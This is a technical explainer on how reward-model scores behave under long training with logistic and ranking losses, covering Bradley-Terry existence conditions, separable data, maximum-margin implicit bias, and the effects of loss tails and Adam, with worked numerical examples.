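# What happens to scores when models are trained for a long time on logistic and ranking losses

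## When does a logistic loss on comparisons have no best score?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a language model to human judgments that nobody can write down as a rule. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model trained on many such comparisons can score new responses. The language model, called the policy, then trains to produce responses with high scores.

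On many data sets, the usual training loss for reward models has no minimum, because whatever scores the network gives, some larger scores give a lower loss. The scores therefore keep growing for as long as training continues. Mathematicians worked out the rules for this growth first for simple linear classifiers and later for parts of deep networks. These rules can be used to predict how a reward model will behave after many passes through its data, though it is less clear how well real reward models fit the predictions. The first step is to determine which data sets have a best finite set of scores.

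### From comparisons to a loss

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer, the head, which turns the model's internal vector at the last token of the response into one number. To train the result on comparisons they need a link between scores and human choices, and nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as p = exp(s) turns strengths into scores, and the probability becomes the logistic function of the difference:

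P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

The score gap of a comparison is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. A gap of 0 gives the preferred response a predicted 50 percent chance of winning the comparison, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent, and only an infinite gap gives 100 percent.

This curve follows from a simple model of annotators described in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024). Each response has a fixed true value for its prompt. Each annotator perceives the value of each response with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick the first response is exactly the logistic function of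 the difference in true values. A finite difference in true values therefore means that annotators are divided. If 70 percent would choose one response and 30 percent the other, the difference is about 0.85.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. For one comparison the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is

loss = log(1 + exp(−gap)),

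and this is the logistic loss. It equals 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 2.13 at a gap of −2, where the network has the pair in the wrong order. It falls all the way as the gap rises, and it stays above zero at every finite gap.

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so it does not determine their overall level. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence* by adding to every score a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. The constant cancels in every comparison between two responses to x, so scores of 5 and 3 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 105 and 103. Because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, the data do not determine whether a response with score 4 to one prompt is better than a response with score 3 to another. Within a prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability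 that people prefer the higher-scored response, and this probability approaches 1 as the gap grows without limit.

### Separable data

Suppose training changes only the head of the network. Each prompt and response then has a fixed list of features φ, and its score is w·φ, where w is the head's weights. The gap for comparison i is w·z_i, where z_i is the feature vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−w·z_i)) over w is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with feature differences as inputs. Sun and colleagues trace this version of the Bradley-Terry model to work by Springall in 1973. The regression has no intercept because any constant in the head cancels in the gap. Features that depend only on the prompt also cancel.

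The data are separable if some weight vector w* puts every comparison in the right order, so that w*·z_i > 0 for all i. A separable problem has no finite minimum, and the proof takes three lines:

Every term of the loss is greater than zero at any finite w, so the total is too. If w* makes every gap positive, scaling it to c·w* multiplies each gap by c, so every term tends to zero as c grows. The total can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so no finite w minimizes the loss.

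*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) also proves that gradient descent cannot converge to a finite w. The slope of the loss in the direction w* is a sum of the terms −(w*·z_i) / (1 + exp(w·z_i)), which are all negative, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. With a small enough fixed step, gradient descent drives the loss to zero, which requires the length of w and every gap to grow without bound. The direction of w does converge, to the maximum-margin direction.

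The three-line argument still holds when the whole network trains, as it normally does. If some setting of all the parameters orders every training pair correctly, doubling the weights of the head doubles every gap and lowers the loss. Multiplying those weights by ever larger numbers takes the loss to zero, as before. A deep network differs in how easily such a setting can exist and in how training gets there.

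### One pair with one label, and one pair with ten

The smallest separable data set is a single comparison. Let the gap g itself be the only parameter, start it at 0, and let it follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The slope of log(1 + exp(−g)) is −1/(1 + exp(g)), so

dg/dt = 1 / (1 + exp(g)).

Multiplying out gives (1 + exp(g)) dg = dt, and integrating from g = 0 at t = 0 gives

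g + exp(g) = t + 1.

For large t the exponential dominates, so g is close to log t. The model's probability that a person would choose the rejected response is 1/(1 + exp(g)), which falls roughly as 1/t. The loss falls at the same rate, which matches the 1/t rate that Soudry and colleagues prove for separable data.

If ten people judge the same pair, and seven prefer the first response and three the second, the total loss is 7 log(1 + exp(−g)) + 3 log(1 + exp(g)), where g is the score gap in favour of the first. The second term grows without limit as g rises, and the total is lowest when exp(g) = 7/3. The best gap is therefore log(7/3), about 0.85, which gives a predicted probability of exactly 0.7. The table shows both cases, with the ten-label loss averaged over its labels so that the speeds are comparable.

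| Training time t | Gap, one label | Predicted chance of the opposite choice, one label | Gap, ten labels split 7 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 10% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1% | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 0.85 |

With ten labels, the gap approaches a finite value and is close to it early in training. With one label, the gap grows without limit, adding about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in training time. At this rate, a gap of 20 would take nearly 500 million units of time, so the scores stay finite in any actual training run. The predicted probability rises quickly, passing 99 percent at about t = 100, even though the only evidence is one person's opinion.

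In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a formula that covers both cases. The Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average, over pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the preference frequency in the data to the frequency that the scores imply. This divergence is a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. Minimising the loss therefore matches the two frequencies for each pair as closely as the network allows. If the frequency in the data is 7 in 10, a finite gap between the scores matches it. If the pair has only one label, the frequency is 1 in 1, and no finite gap can match it.

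Even ten labels per pair do not guarantee a finite best score gap, because no finite gap is best when all the labels agree. If 95 percent of people would choose the same response, ten independent judges all agree about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). For a 70-30 pair, the chance is only about 3 percent, so repeated labels restrain the scores best on contested pairs.

### Two conditions for a finite estimate

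Statisticians answered the general question separately for logistic regression and for tournaments, long before anyone trained a reward model.

A finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists if and only if the data overlap, meaning that every nonzero w puts at least one comparison in the right order and at least one in the wrong order. The data can fail to overlap in two ways. Under complete separation, which is the separable case above, some w makes every gap positive. Under quasi-complete separation, some nonzero w makes no gap negative but leaves at least one at exactly zero. The result for logistic regression comes from *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984). *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates it in terms that apply directly to comparisons.

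The middle case is relevant to preference data. Suppose the data contains the contested pair, with its 7 to 3 split, and a second pair on another prompt with a single label, and that each of the four responses has its own free score. No scores can satisfy all eleven labels, so the training error never reaches zero, but the score gap in the second pair still has no finite best value. A reward model whose training accuracy stays below 100 percent can therefore still have scores that grow without limit on part of its data.

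In the tournament version, each team has one free score. Lester Ford Jr. proved in 1957 that finite estimates exist if and only if the teams cannot be divided into two groups such that the first group won every game between the groups. This form of the result is from *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000). If such a division exists, raising every score in the winning group by the same amount widens the gaps between the groups without changing the gaps inside them, so the loss falls. One can repeat this without end.

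Ford's condition can be stated in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any item to any other by following arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states this as necessary and sufficient for a unique finite estimate, once some convention fixes the free constant. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), which credits Ernst Zermelo (1929) along with Ford, cautions that the arrows must lead both ways between any two items, so a chain of comparisons linking all the items is not enough. This matters when planning data collection, because the directions of the arrows are known only after the labels are collected.

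Butler and Whelan connect the two theorems by treating the tournament as a logistic regression. If no two teams can each reach the other by following the arrows, the data are completely separated; if all of them can, the data overlap; anything in between is quasi-complete separation. Suppose a prompt has three responses. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the arrows never lead back, and the best scores lie infinitely far apart. The same holds for a ranked list of any length under a ranking loss, which is a loss that depends only on score differences within a prompt, summed over the pairs of the list. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every response can reach every other, and the best scores are all equal, with a predicted chance of one half for each comparison.

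So for a network flexible enough to give any score to any response, the data are separable exactly when the arrows form no cycle. Two opposite labels on the same pair count as a cycle of length two.

### Why data from people who disagree are usually separable

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, on which two reasonable annotators may differ. This disagreement keeps the scores finite only when it produces contradictory labels, as it did for the pair with ten labels. If each pair has only one label, the data cannot contain contradictory labels for the same pair, even if annotators would have disagreed about it.

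Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with one pair of responses each, and 70 percent of people would choose the first response in every pair. One annotator labels each pair, picking the first response about 700 times and the second about 300 times. In the win graph, each prompt contributes two points and one arrow between them, with no path in the opposite direction. A network that can fit each pair separately lowers its loss by pushing about 700 score gaps toward plus infinity and about 300 toward minus infinity, although the true gap is 0.85 for every pair.

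A less flexible model can have a finite best score on the same labels. Suppose its only feature marks whether a response is of the first kind or the second. The score gap between the two kinds is then the same for every prompt. With 700 labels favoring one kind and 300 favoring the other, the loss is lowest when that gap is log(7/3). The shared feature pools the single labels, which has the same effect as collecting repeated labels for each comparison. Whether a finite best score exists therefore depends as much on the network, particularly its number of features per comparison, as on the annotators.

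For fixed features, Candès and Sur recall a sharp threshold that Thomas Cover found in the 1960s. If the labels are coin flips, unrelated to the features, then large datasets are almost surely separable when the number of features exceeds half the number of examples, and almost surely overlap when it is below half. Candès and Sur prove that when the labels depend on normally distributed features, the threshold ratio of features to examples is lower, and it falls toward zero as the signal gets stronger. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, the change between overlapping and separable data matched their formula. By Cover's count, a reward model that trained only its head, on 4,096 features, could fit pure noise on up to about 8,000 comparisons, and somewhat more if the labels depended on the features. On 100,000 contested comparisons, it would most likely face overlapping data, and its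 scores would have a finite best value.

Training the whole network removes that limit for practical purposes. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style transformers on random bit strings, which have no pattern to learn, and found that the networks could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 0.78 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers trained on random labels. At the lower figure, a reward model with 8 billion parameters could store about 6 billion bits. A preference label is one bit, so a data set of a million comparisons needs at most one million. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in Morris and colleagues' capacity measurements had about 7 million parameters, but the estimated capacity is more than a thousand times what the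 labels need. It is therefore very likely that some setting of the parameters fits every label, though capacity alone does not show that ordinary fine-tuning finds one.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, make the same argument for direct preference optimization. This method applies the logistic loss to the policy, using the policy's log-probabilities relative to those of a reference model in place of scores. They prove that if no response occurs in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, every optimal solution has an infinite gap on every pair. They grant that this set-up is simplistic but think it is closer to practice than it looks, because typical datasets have only one or a few labels per pair while the networks have billions of parameters.

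Some data sets do have a best score because their comparisons conflict. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that human preferences can run in cycles, A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison. No network of any size can assign scores that agree with all three preferences. The same problem arises when people label the same pair more than once and disagree. Both cases require the same responses to appear in several comparisons, but Sun and colleagues note that in typical reward-model data each response appears in only one. Near-duplicate responses with opposite labels are a borderline case because a large network can in principle tell them apart but may need a great many training steps to do so.

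Most reward models aren't trained long enough for this to happen. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for a single epoch, one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Each label then affects the parameters only once, so the network lowers the loss in that pass mostly by learning what the comparisons have in common, and the 300 minority labels in the example above push the scores in the opposite direction from the other 700. From the second epoch on, the network trains on the same labels again and can begin to fit them individually.

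## Where do the scores go once every training pair is in the right order?

On separable data, gradient descent lengthens the head's weight vector w without limit. The model's ranking of new responses depends only on the direction of w, and many directions order the training pairs correctly. With more features than comparisons there can be infinitely many, as Vardi notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), and some do much better on new data than others. Gradient descent approaches only one of them, the maximum-margin direction.

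### The maximum-margin theorem

Soudry and colleagues prove this limit for separable data with fixed features and a smooth loss that decreases to zero and whose slope shrinks like exp(−gap) when the gap is large. The logistic loss qualifies. Training has to be plain gradient descent on the summed loss with a fixed step size η. For the logistic loss, η must be below 8/σ², where σ² is the largest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices z_i z_iᵀ. The starting weights can be anything. After t steps the weights are

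w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ solves the problem

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·z_i ≥ 1 for every comparison i.

This problem is the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classification method. Its solution is the shortest weight vector w that gives every comparison a gap of at least 1. This vector also has the largest margin, where the margin is the smallest gap divided by the length of w. When each candidate is scaled so that its smallest gap is 1, its margin is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest candidate has the largest margin.

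The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The exceptions have probability zero if the features come from a continuous distribution, and even for them the residual grows no faster than log log t. Since ŵ log t grows faster than the residual, w converges in direction to ŵ, and its length grows like ‖ŵ‖ log t. The weights grow faster on data that are harder to separate, because ‖ŵ‖ is 1 divided by the maximum margin.

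The limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights or the step size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same limit for larger constant steps, at which the loss may not fall steadily. In ordinary classification, a model with an intercept converges to a slightly different solution, in which the intercept counts towards the length of w. This does not happen with preference data, because the intercept cancels in a comparison.

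For a reward model, the theorem applies only when the head is trained and the language model beneath it is frozen. The limit can be different with other optimizers, such as Adam, or when every layer is trained.

### Why the smallest gaps take over

One step of gradient descent on the logistic loss adds to w the vector

η Σ z_i / (1 + exp(w·z_i)).

Each comparison pulls w towards its own feature difference z_i. The strength of the pull is the model's predicted probability of the opposite choice, which is close to exp(−gap) once the gap is large.

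Suppose two comparisons have gaps of 5 and 8. The one with the smaller gap pulls about 20 times as hard, because exp(3) is about 20. If w doubles in length without changing direction, the gaps become 10 and 16 and the ratio of pulls rises to about 400. At three times the original length, it is about 8,000. The difference between the gaps grows in proportion to the length of w, so the ratio grows exponentially. In the long run, nearly all of the gradient comes from the comparisons with the smallest gaps, which are the support vectors.

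Since w grows without limit, its starting value and early history matter less and less. What remains is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Rescaled so that the smallest gap is 1, the limit has the form

ŵ = Σ α_i z_i, with α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 unless ŵ·z_i = 1.

Together with the requirement that every gap be at least 1, these are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the general optimality conditions for problems with inequality constraints. For this problem a short calculation shows that they are enough. Let v be any other weight vector that gives every comparison a gap of at least 1. Then

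ŵ·v = Σ α_i (z_i·v) ≥ Σ α_i = Σ α_i (z_i·ŵ) = ‖ŵ‖².

Since ŵ·v is at most ‖ŵ‖‖v‖, it follows that ‖v‖ ≥ ‖ŵ‖, so no vector that meets the constraints is shorter than ŵ.

The weight vector w grows logarithmically because no other growth rate makes the gradient match the speed at which w changes. If w is ŵ log t, each support vector has a gap of log t, so its contribution to the gradient is weighted by exp(−log t) = 1/t. The vector ŵ log t changes at the rate ŵ/t, which also shrinks as 1/t.

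This sketch assumes that the direction of w settles. Soudry and colleagues remove the assumption by guessing the form of w and bounding the error. They write w(t) = ŵ log t + w̃ + r(t), where w̃ is a constant vector with η exp(−w̃·z_i) = α_i for every support vector, and track how ‖r‖² changes. The support vectors can only shrink it. If one of their gaps is larger than it would be with r = 0, its pull is weaker than needed to keep w on the guessed path, and if the gap is smaller, its pull is stronger. The remaining comparisons can lengthen r, but each has a gap of at least θ log t with θ > 1, so together they add at most a constant times t^(−θ) per unit of time. The total over infinite time is finite, so r stays bounded. This short proof covers the exponential loss exp(−gap) and infinitely small steps. The full proof adds bounds for finite steps and for the difference between the logistic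 and exponential losses.

If the support vectors span all the feature differences, r goes to zero for almost all data sets. The gap of support vector i then approaches log(ηt/α_i), so doubling the step size adds only log 2, about 0.7. The limit depends most on support vectors with a large α_i, and their gaps are smaller than those of the other support vectors by a constant.

### An example in two dimensions

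To illustrate the theorem, Soudry and colleagues built a classification data set whose maximum-margin direction is known exactly. The support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in the positive class and their negatives in the other class. The other twelve points, six per class, are random and lie farther from the boundary.

Reversing the sign of the negative-class points, as when forming feature differences, gives two copies each of (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). The solution is ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), which gives every support vector a gap of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Its length is 0.71, so the maximum margin is 1/‖ŵ‖ = 1.41. The KKT conditions hold with α_i = 1/8 for each of the four points, since the points sum to (4, 4) and (4, 4)/8 = ŵ.

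With only these four points, if w starts at zero, symmetry keeps it on the diagonal, and it has the right direction from the first step. With a step size of 1/σ², which is 1/8 here, each step raises the common gap g by 1/(1 + exp(g)). This is the same update as for a single comparison with a single label, so the gap again grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

The twelve other points break the symmetry. At the start, every comparison has the same weight of one half in the gradient, so points far from the boundary, which have longer feature vectors, strongly affect the direction of w. Their influence fades as their gaps outgrow those of the support vectors. In the paper's plots, the length of w grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps t and the loss falls as 1/t, while the angle between w and ŵ shrinks much more slowly.

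### How slowly the direction settles

The loss falls as 1/t. For almost every data set, the distance between the normalised weights and the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t, and so does the shortfall in the margin. Doubling the number of steps halves the loss, but halving an error proportional to 1/log t requires squaring the number of steps. If a run reaches some error after 1,000 steps, it needs a million steps to halve that error and a trillion to halve it again. In Vardi's terms, the number of steps is exponential in 1 divided by the desired accuracy.

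An example with two comparisons shows both speeds. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses the feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 2), which give ŵ = (1, 0.5), so the ratio of the two weights should approach 2. With the exponential loss, infinitely small steps and weights that start at zero, the gaps are exactly log(1 + t) and log(1 + 4t). The values in the table are calculated from these formulas.

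| Time t | Loss | Gap of (1, 0) | Gap of (0, 2) | Ratio of weights (limit 2) | Share of maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.29 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 1.54 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 97% |
| 1 million | 0.0000012 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 1.82 | 98% |
| 1 million million | about 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 29.0 | 1.90 | 99% |

The difference between the two gaps settles at log 4, about 1.4. The gaps become equal only in relative terms, as 1.4 becomes small next to a gap of 28. No one trains a reward model for a million million steps, so in practice the weights stop well short of their limiting ratio. The margin can still be close to its maximum, reaching 94 percent of it after 100 units of time.

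Sometimes part of the error comes from the starting weights. Soudry and colleagues use a single data point, (1, 0), to show that their rates cannot be improved in general. The gradient never changes the second weight, so it keeps its starting value and becomes small only relative to the first weight, which grows like log t. The same happens to any weights in a reward head that don't affect any training comparison, such as those on features of the prompt alone.

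Early in training, w approaches the maximum-margin direction faster than the limiting rate suggests. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, studies this phase for the exponential loss with feature vectors of length at most 1. In the simulations, w turned most of the way towards the maximum-margin direction early on and then mainly grew longer. Bao's proven guarantee is much weaker. For a margin γ, it typically ensures only a cosine of about √γ between w and the maximum-margin direction. With a margin of 0.04, the cosine is 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees.

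Bao also bounds the loss at every time t, assuming infinitely small training steps. If the average loss starts at 1, it lies between 1/(1 + t) and 1/(1 + γ²t), where γ is the margin. With a margin of 0.01, the upper bound doesn't fall to one half until t = 10,000. The constant in the theorem's 1/t rate can therefore be very large when the data are barely separable.

Slow convergence of the direction does not by itself harm predictions on new data. Vardi reports a result by Ohad Shamir that, after far fewer steps than the direction needs to converge, the weights already have a large enough margin on enough of the data to avoid overfitting.

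Larger steps can remove most of the delay, which arises because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Nacson and colleagues divide the gradient by the loss and use a step size of 1/√(t + 1). The gap to the maximum margin then shrinks at least as fast as log t/√t, but the weights also grow much faster, roughly as √t, and the scores grow with them. With feature vectors of length at most 1, a margin of 0.5 and weights that start at zero, the weight vector's length after 10,000 steps is about 100 or more, compared with about 18 for a fixed step size.

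There is some evidence that weights grow logarithmically in ordinary networks too. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. The length of the last layer's weights was 13.6 after 50 epochs, 19.6 after 200, 25.9 after 2,000 and 27.5 after 4,000. Eighty times as much training only doubled it, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 9.1 to 8.9 percent, while the loss on those images rose. A 0.2-point improvement in one run is weak evidence that the direction was still getting better. The growth of the weights is clearer, although the theorem does not strictly apply because all layers were being trained.

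### Which comparisons become support vectors

In preference data, the support vectors are the comparisons with the smallest score gaps under the limiting model. A gap can be small because the two responses have nearly the same features, or because the label contradicts the pattern in the other labels. Deleting all the other comparisons would not change the limit. Almost every data set has at most as many support vectors as features, so for a head with 4,096 features, at most 4,096 comparisons determine the limit, however many the data set contains.

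One nearly tied pair can greatly change the solution. Suppose a response has two features, its quality and some irrelevant quirk of style. In 999 comparisons, the preferred response is better by 1 in quality and has the same style, so the feature difference is z = (1, 0). The maximum-margin solution is (1, 0), and the model ranks by quality alone. Now add one comparison between two equally good responses that differ by 0.1 in style. The annotator arbitrarily picks the one with more of the quirk, so z = (0, 0.1). To give this comparison a gap of 1, the weight on style must be 10, and the solution becomes (1, 10). If the annotator had picked the other response, the solution would be (1, −10), so one arbitrary label out of 1,000 determines the sign of the model's largest weight.

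A wrong label has a similar effect. If we replace the tied pair with a comparison in which the annotator mistakenly preferred a response that is 1 worse in quality and has 0.5 more of the quirk, then z = (−1, 0.5) for that comparison. The data are still separable, because a large enough weight on the quirk outweighs the loss in quality. The solution is (1, 4). The mislabelled comparison has coefficient α_i = 8, and the coefficients of the 999 correct ones sum to 9. On new data, the model in the limit prefers the worse response whenever that response has more of the quirk by over a quarter of the difference in quality.

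Training approaches these limits slowly. With the logistic loss and weights that start at zero, the quality weight in the second example climbs to almost 7 within about 3 units of time, while the style weight barely reaches 1.5. At that point the mislabelled pair is firmly in the wrong order, and the model still ranks mostly by quality. The pair moves into the right order only at about t = 35, which takes more than 4,000 passes through the data even at the largest step size the theorem covers. Training on small batches would need fewer passes because it takes many steps per pass. The majority of pairs determines the direction of the weights until the mislabelled pair is in the right order and can act as a support vector. A short run and a very long run on the same data can therefore produce models that disagree about new responses, even though the long run has the lower training loss.

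The examples have two features and many comparisons that share them. But when there are far more features than comparisons, a linear model can almost always fit all the labels exactly, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out, so some w solves w·z_i = 1 for all i. If the feature differences z_i are also at right angles to each other, the shortest such w is the sum of the vectors z_i/‖z_i‖². Its coefficients are all positive, so it meets the KKT conditions and every comparison is a support vector.

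Each gap then grows independently of the others and approaches log(ηt‖z_i‖²). The gaps differ only by constants that depend on the distance between the two responses' features, so the scores don't measure how strong a preference is. But a wrong label no longer affects comparisons with unrelated features. Real reward models are presumably between the two extremes, since their comparisons share some features and have others that occur in only one pair.

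### More than two responses

The theorem has a version for the cross-entropy loss, the form of the logistic loss for many classes. Each class k has its own weight vector w_k, and an input belongs to the class with the highest score. For almost every separable data set and small enough steps, Soudry and colleagues prove that

w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + a bounded residual,

where the vectors ŵ_k together minimise Σ‖w_k‖² under the condition that for every training input the correct class leads each other class by at least 1.

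The same reasoning applies when people choose the best of several responses and the loss is the cross-entropy over their scores. A single w scores all the responses, and ŵ is the shortest vector for which the chosen response scores at least 1 higher than each of the others. Late in training, the gradient comes almost entirely from the responses that score closest to the chosen one.

Ranked lists need no separate theorem when the ranking loss is logistic, because each pair in the list counts as one comparison. If each response's score can vary independently, only pairs of neighbours in the list can be support vectors, so the scores end up equally spaced.

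### The tail of the loss

The argument for the maximum margin depends on the tail of the loss, meaning how fast its slope falls at large gaps. For two training pairs with gaps of g and 1.5g, an exponential tail makes the slope at the second pair exp(−0.5g) times the slope at the first, and this ratio goes to zero as g grows. If the slope instead falls as 1/gap², the ratio is 1/1.5², or about 0.44, at every g. The second pair then keeps its influence on training, and the limit is no longer the maximum-margin direction.

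Nacson and colleagues work this out for the feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 2), with a loss that equals 1/gap for gaps above 1. The two weights then grow as the cube roots of 3t and 1.5t. Their ratio tends to the cube root of 2, about 1.26, whereas the maximum-margin ratio is 2. The gap of the second comparison stays 59 percent larger than that of the first, while under the exponential loss the ratio of the two gaps tends to 1. The scores also grow faster than under the exponential loss. At t = 1,000 the smaller gap is about 14, compared with 6.9.

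More generally, Nacson and colleagues prove convergence to the maximum margin for a large family of losses whose slope falls faster than any power of the gap. Most of their results assume that the weights and gradients each converge to some direction, but they prove convergence without this assumption for slopes that fall like exp(−gap^ν) with ν above 0.25. They also show that, with fixed steps, the exponential tail has the best rate among a broad range of tails, at 1/log t. They call this somewhat surprising and have no intuitive explanation for it.

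The probit loss, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal distribution's, has a lighter tail and leads to the same direction. For a single comparison with one label, its gap grows roughly as √(2 log t). After a million units of time it is a little over 5, compared with about 14 for the logistic loss. The probit model is still no less certain, because its curve converts a gap of 5 into a more extreme probability than the logistic curve gives for 14.

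### When only part of the data is separable

Preference data can contain some comparisons that conflict and many that do not. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) shows that such data uniquely determine a largest separable subset. Under gradient descent, the weights approach a ray that starts at a fixed point, and they keep moving along it in the maximum-margin direction of that subset. The fixed point is the finite best solution for the remaining, conflicting comparisons.

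The weights converge to the finite part much faster than to the direction of the ray. The error in the finite part shrinks as (log t)²/√t, while the error in the direction shrinks as log log t/log t. Ignoring constants, after a trillion steps the error in the finite part is less than 0.001, while the error in the direction is still about 0.12.

Suppose the earlier pair, with ten labels split 7 to 3, is trained alongside a second pair with one label, and each gap is a separate parameter. The contested gap stays at 0.85, while the other reaches 13.8 at t = 1 million. The larger gap reflects only the number of labels and the length of training, not a far stronger preference. Repeated labels on contested pairs limit the gap of a single-label pair only if its feature difference overlaps with theirs.

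## Does the limit change with the optimizer, weight decay or a deep network?

Developers usually train reward models with the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW, often add weight decay, and update every layer of the network. Each of these differences from plain gradient descent on a linear head can change the direction in which the weights grow, and Adam also makes the scores grow much faster.

### Why the optimizer decides how to measure the margin

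The margin is the smallest gap divided by the size of w, which can be measured in more than one way. Gradient descent corresponds to the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of w, because a small step against the gradient lowers the loss more than any other step of the same Euclidean length. If we instead limit how far any single weight may move, the best step moves every weight by the full limit, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. This method, sign descent, corresponds to the max norm, the largest absolute value of any weight.

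Both methods are forms of steepest descent, which takes the best step of a given size, measured in some norm. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that steepest descent on a linear model maximises the margin in that norm.

For the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, a short argument shows why. Let γ be the largest margin in the chosen norm, and let u be a vector of norm 1 that attains it, so that u·z_i ≥ γ for every comparison. Moving along u would raise every gap at a rate of at least γ, so the loss would shrink at a relative rate of at least γ. Steepest descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it does at least as well. If w starts at zero and travels a total distance s, the loss falls from L₀ to at most L₀ exp(−γs). No single term exceeds the total, so every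 gap is at least γs − log L₀. Since the norm of w is at most s, the margin is at least γ − (log L₀)/s, which tends to γ as s grows.

The two norms can lead to different rankings even with one comparison. Suppose the preferred response is better by 3 in quality and also has 1 more of an irrelevant quirk of style, so z = (3, 1). Gradient descent from zero moves along z, and its Euclidean maximum-margin solution is (0.3, 0.1). Sign descent raises both weights equally, and its max-norm solution is (0.25, 0.25). Both solutions give the training pair a gap of 1. In a new pair, one response is better by 1 in quality and has 2 less of the quirk. The Euclidean solution scores that response 0.1 higher than the other, while the max-norm solution scores it 0.25 lower. In a head with thousands of features, sign descent would likewise give each feature that barely differs between the two responses as much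 weight as the feature that differs most.

### Adam on the whole training set

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Each step changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε, the stability constant, prevents division by zero. Its usual value is 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient changes little from step to step, m is close to the gradient and √v is close to its absolute value. The ratio is then near plus or minus 1, and Adam behaves like sign descent.

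*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam has the same limit as sign descent, the direction with the largest max-norm margin. The theorem covers a linear model with logistic or exponential loss on separable data. Every step must use the whole training set, and ε, the constant Adam adds to the denominator of its update, must be zero. Adam's running average of gradients, m, must decay at least as fast as its running average of squared gradients, v, which holds for the usual settings. The learning rate must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the result to more than two classes.

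The margin converges faster with Adam than with gradient descent. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the margin error falls as t^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. With gradient descent, halving the error requires squaring the number of steps.

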